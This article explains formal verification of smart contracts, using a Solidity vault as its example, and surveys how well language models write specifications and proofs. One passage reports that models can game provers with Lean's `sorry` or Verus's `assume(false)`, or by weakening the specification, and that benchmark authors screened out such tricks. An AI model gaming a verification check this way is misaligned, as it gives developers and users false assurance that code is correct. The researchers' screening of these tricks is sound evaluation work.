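The following vault also records the total of all deposits:

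```solidity
function deposit(uint256 amount) external {
    token.transferFrom(msg.sender, address(this), amount);
    balances[msg.sender] += amount;
    total += amount;
}

function withdraw(uint256 amount) external {
    require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
    unchecked {
        balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
        total -= amount;
    }
    token.transfer(msg.sender, amount);
}
```

The invariant is that the users' balances add up to `total`.

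1. **Deployment.** Every balance is 0 and so is `total`.
2. **Deposit.** The additions are checked, so either the call reverts and changes nothing, or one balance and `total` both rise by exactly `amount`.
3. **Withdrawal.** The guard ensures that the caller's balance is at least `amount`, so the first subtraction cannot wrap. By the invariant, `total` is the sum of all balances and therefore at least as large as the caller's, so the second subtraction cannot wrap either. Both numbers fall by exactly `amount`.

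No other function changes these variables, so the invariant holds in every reachable state.

Without the guard, nothing in the third step rules out a balance smaller than `amount`. A prover would typically report a counterexample such as this one, in which Alice has 100 and requests 150:

| | Alice's balance | Other balances | Sum of balances | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
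| After | 2^256 − 50 | 900 | 2^256 + 850 | 850 |

The proof fails only if the specification adds the balances as ordinary whole numbers. If it uses Solidity's wrapping arithmetic, 2^256 + 850 becomes 850, which equals `total`. The unguarded vault would then satisfy the invariant for every input, even though Alice could empty it.

A true invariant can also fail the induction step. One example is that no user's balance ever exceeds `total`. Suppose Alice and Bob each have 100 and `total` is also 100. Neither balance exceeds `total`, but if Alice withdraws 100, `total` falls to 0 and Bob's balance exceeds it. The vault can never reach the state before the withdrawal, but the prover can't rule that state out unless someone supplies the stronger invariant about the sum of the balances.

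### Bounded checking, automated proof and interactive proof

| Method | What a successful result covers | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded checking | Every input, up to a limit on calls or passes through a loop | The property and the limit |
| Automated proof | Every input and any number of calls | The property, and often invariants and intermediate steps |
| Interactive proof | Any property that can be stated mathematically | The property and the argument, which a language model can now help to write |

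Unlike fuzzing, bounded checking covers every case within its limit. If it examines all sequences of up to three calls, it covers every amount and every caller in those sequences, but it misses a fault that takes a fourth call to trigger.

Solidity's SMTChecker has one engine for bounded checking and another for automated proof. The bounded engine checks each function separately, so it can raise false alarms about states that the contract never reaches. The proof engine covers any number of transactions and tries to find the inductive invariants automatically. Both treat `require` as a condition that callers must meet and `assert` as a property to prove.

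The Certora Prover checks compiled contracts against rules written in a separate language. Solidity cannot add up all the balances in a vault because it keeps no list of the accounts that have one. In Certora's language, users can define an extra variable that exists only for the proof and keeps a running total by updating whenever the contract writes to a balance. The prover normally repeats a loop's code a fixed number of times. If the user sets it to ignore longer runs, the result is also bounded, because it covers only runs within that limit.

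Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover, and Verus is a prover for Rust programs. Both turn the code and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to a solver. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), programmers still often have to add assertions, loop invariants and clauses showing that a loop ends.

In an interactive prover such as Lean or Rocq, the user writes the argument in steps that the software checks. This allows much more complicated proofs, but writing them used to take a lot of expert work. The Dafny post cites CompCert, a verified C compiler whose correctness proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof writing suits language models unusually well because a small checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that makes a mistake can try again.

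### How well do models write verified code?

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test from that year. "Vericoding" means writing a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. The researchers gave nine models up to five attempts on most tasks and showed them the prover's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
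|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models could usually write the program easily but had difficulty with the proof. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. The researchers inspected a sample of the successful solutions and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated from other languages. Some of the successful proofs therefore established less than the original task required.

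Results in Lean have improved greatly since then. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) describes VERINA as a set of 189 tasks from introductory programming exercises. The best model in the vericoding test solved 15.3 per cent of them. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8 per cent with ordinary Lean tools, and 74.6 per cent when it planned the program and the proof together. Part of the increase comes from the set-up, since an agent with Lean tools can get feedback as it works.

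CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks based on HumanEval, is harder because the model must also write the specification and then prove it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. The best systems in the original 2025 study completed the whole process for one task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer agents, and the best completed 59.

Most of the remaining failures came from faulty reference specifications. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of the findings. The agents completed between 75.2 and 96.2 per cent of the tasks with sound specifications. They judged whether their own specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected the best agent's work. CLEVER's reference specifications are short, and experts wrote them for a benchmark about formal proof. About half still contained errors,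 so anyone writing a specification for a complicated contract has reason to worry about errors too.

A program can also be proved correct and still be too slow to use. VERINA sets no limit on running time, and *P³* notes that agents sometimes meet the specification with exponentially slow programs. On Ethereum, such a function could run out of gas and revert on all but the smallest inputs. It would still satisfy a specification that only describes successful calls.

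Most of these tasks involve a single textbook function, without money, competing users or calls to outside contracts. The results are good evidence that current models can write proofs about small programs, but weaker evidence that they can do so for whole financial protocols.

### Proofs about existing software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had small programs for fuzz testing, and the researchers turned the expected outcome of these tests into formal properties.

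EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. Rocq checked the proofs, which establish that the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could not give the same assurance, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

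The proofs assume a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of Linux. They don't rule out faults in parts of a library that the fuzz tests never call, or wrong answers that a library returns without crashing. Claude patched some libraries before it could complete the proof, so their proofs don't apply to the unpatched versions.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's own observation that most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard library. Leip's team proved a security property of a program for the more common x86 processors, but its proof also relies on narrow assumptions, including that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine and that Linux grants every request for memory.

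The attempts to prove the property also led Claude to find and fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Rocq checks the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines, so people only have to examine the specifications and the model of the machine.

This approach works well because almost no library is supposed to crash, so the same property applies to nearly all of them. No equally simple property works for a vault, because a revert is often the right response and whether a payment is correct depends on the vault's rules.

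Trail of Bits used agents to study more specific behaviour in the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran them correctly. Almost no tools existed for Miden's own low-level language. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how agents spent the six months before the audit building several, including a static analyser, a decompiler that makes the code easier to read, and a Lean model of how the machine executes instructions.

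The tools found real faults. One was a missing check on a value supplied by the person running the program, who could have exploited this to forge signatures and steal account holders' money. The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness covering a large part of Miden's core library. These proofs are about the Lean model, so they apply to the real machine only as far as the model matches it.

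### True theorems that miss the fault

The proof of the vault's invariant is sound, but the invariant leaves out most of what a depositor cares about. If a programmer accidentally repeats the last line of `withdraw`, the vault pays twice for every withdrawal. The balances still add up to `total`, so the invariant holds, but it doesn't cover the tokens in the vault. A postcondition requiring that the user receive exactly `amount` could catch this.

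The same kind of invariant holds throughout the share-rounding attack because it does not constrain the value of a share. If the specification also limited a depositor's round-trip loss, as the earlier fuzz test did, a prover would find a donation that breaks this limit in an undefended vault.

The theft from Balancer shows how expensive such an omission can be. Certora had proved that nobody could create shares in Balancer's stable pools without adding assets. The attackers did not violate this property, because they paid for their shares, but at a price they had pushed down through rounding.

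Formal proofs can cover economic properties once someone states them. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof about a blockchain's rules for reserve balances. The main property is that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its gas fees when it runs. An expert needed four weeks for the proof in July 2025, and Category now expects agents could do over 95 per cent of it.

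Some theorems are true only because their assumptions are impossible. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, which made the statement true because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. A contract's specification can have the same problem if its preconditions contradict one another. A simple safeguard is to require at least one realistic state and input that satisfy all the preconditions.

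### Assumptions about other contracts

The vault calls a token contract, so a proof about the vault needs some description of what that token does. The obvious assumption, that a transfer of 100 units delivers 100 units, is false for tokens that deduct a fee. With a 2 per cent fee, ten deposits of 100 leave the vault with 980 units, while its recorded balances add up to 1,000. The balances still match `total`, but the last users to withdraw will not get all their money.

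Assumptions about price oracles are harder to choose. If the prover assumes that the reported price is always right, it can prove a lending contract safe even though a wrong price could cause losses, as one did at Moonwell. If the prover allows any price, it can't prove that the collateral covers the loans, because the price might fall to zero. Someone has to choose a range and a maximum rate of change for the price, and the usefulness of the proof depends on how realistic those limits are.

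The prover must also allow for outside code that calls back into the contract. The vault above updates both numbers before it pays, so the invariant holds whenever the token's code runs. If `withdraw` updated `total` only after the payment, the invariant would be false during the payment. A proof that assumed each call runs without interruption would not cover this case.

Similar mismatches arise when a language model translates a program into a formal model. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model etcd's version of Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real program.

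Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules, because fixing a bug in one rule corrects every translation that uses it. They also suggest running the program and its formal model on the same generated inputs, a form of differential testing. This can reveal differences between the two but cannot prove them equivalent.

### Faults in compilers and provers

A proof about Solidity source code assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. *ParityFuzz* (Su, Ye et al., 2026) tested this by generating unusual Solidity programs and comparing what six compilers did with them. It found 64 previously unknown inconsistencies. Developers confirmed 27 of these as bugs and had fixed 11.

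The inconsistencies are of four types:

- Both compilers reject a program, but only one gives a useful error message.
- One compiler accepts a program that the other rejects.
- Both accept it, but only one version runs successfully.
- Both versions run successfully but give different results.

The last type is the most dangerous for a verified contract, because the compiled program can violate the proven property without any visible error. Su and colleagues could compare running programs for only four of the six compilers. Several of the compilers target different blockchains, so the total doesn't measure how often the standard Solidity compiler compiles a program incorrectly. The result is mainly a warning to developers who prove a contract correct for Ethereum and then recompile it for another chain.

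Proofs about compiled code avoid this problem, which is one reason Leip's team works at that level. But each proof covers only one compiled version, so the developers have to repeat it after any change to the code or the compiler settings.

Provers can have bugs too. Lean and Rocq reduce the risk by checking every proof with a small core program. Automated provers usually rely on a large solver and on the software that turns the code into formulas. The Ethereum Foundation lists what readers must still trust in a set of Lean proofs about SP1, another system that produces evidence of correct execution. The list includes the tools that translated SP1's rules into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms, which are statements the proofs assume without proving.

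A model can also bypass the prover. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and `assume(false)` in Verus makes any conclusion provable. Bursuc and colleagues rejected solutions that used such tricks and prevented models from changing the specification to make it trivial.

### Who checks a specification that a model wrote?

If one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the same mistake can appear in all three. A model that omits the balance check from a `withdraw` function may also omit that requirement from the specification, and the prover will accept the code.

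*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with a faulty program. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The faulty code failed verification against many of the generated specifications, which would alert a developer. In the more dangerous cases, the prover accepted the faulty program, more often because the specification was misled by the code than because it was too weak. On one group of programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 17 misled specifications and 12 weak ones.

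Hiding the code keeps it from influencing the specification, but the specification can still be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and asked only for specifications. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 per cent of them, and other leading models on 51.1 to 57.8 per cent. The agents often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Their faulty specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones.

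To grade the specifications, the researchers converted them into programs and ran them on answers known to be right or wrong. Many of the test cases were "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break each other's solutions. These exposed errors that the official tests did not. A language model used as a judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that this method caught.

A reference specification allows a stricter comparison. In *VerusEval* (2026), the prover could show equivalence to the reference for fewer than half of the accepted specifications. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since the prover may have failed to find a proof. Someone also has to write the reference first, and it can contain errors, as CLEVER's did.

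Mutation testing can also evaluate specifications, scoring each by how many mutants the prover rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this to a function that swaps upper and lower case. The specification `ensures true`, which requires nothing, scores 0.09, a weak generated one scores 0.36, and an exact one scores 0.94. `ensures true` scores above zero only because the prover failed on one mutant for an unrelated reason. The score can rank specifications, but it doesn't identify which clause needs to change.

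Examples that should fail are easier to interpret. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared generated specifications for 110 Dafny programs with expert solutions and found problems in four. The researchers then added test statements that a correct specification should make unprovable. Whenever Dafny accepted one, they returned the error to the model, and Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. The programs were probably much simpler than the Codeforces problems, which would help explain the low error rate.

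The same technique works for the vault. A specification should rule out a withdrawal of 150 from a balance of 100, a second payment for the same withdrawal, and a deposit of 15,000 that can be redeemed for only 12,500. Someone who understands the vault can check these cases even if they can't read the proof.

People can also spread the work of checking across many programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a generator that people define once for a type of task and then use to produce a specification for each program. Its example is translation from Rocq to Lean, where the result must always have the same meaning as the original. Standard tokens and vaults could share specifications in a similar way. But someone would still need to decide what users are owed under a contract with a new way of pricing or lending.
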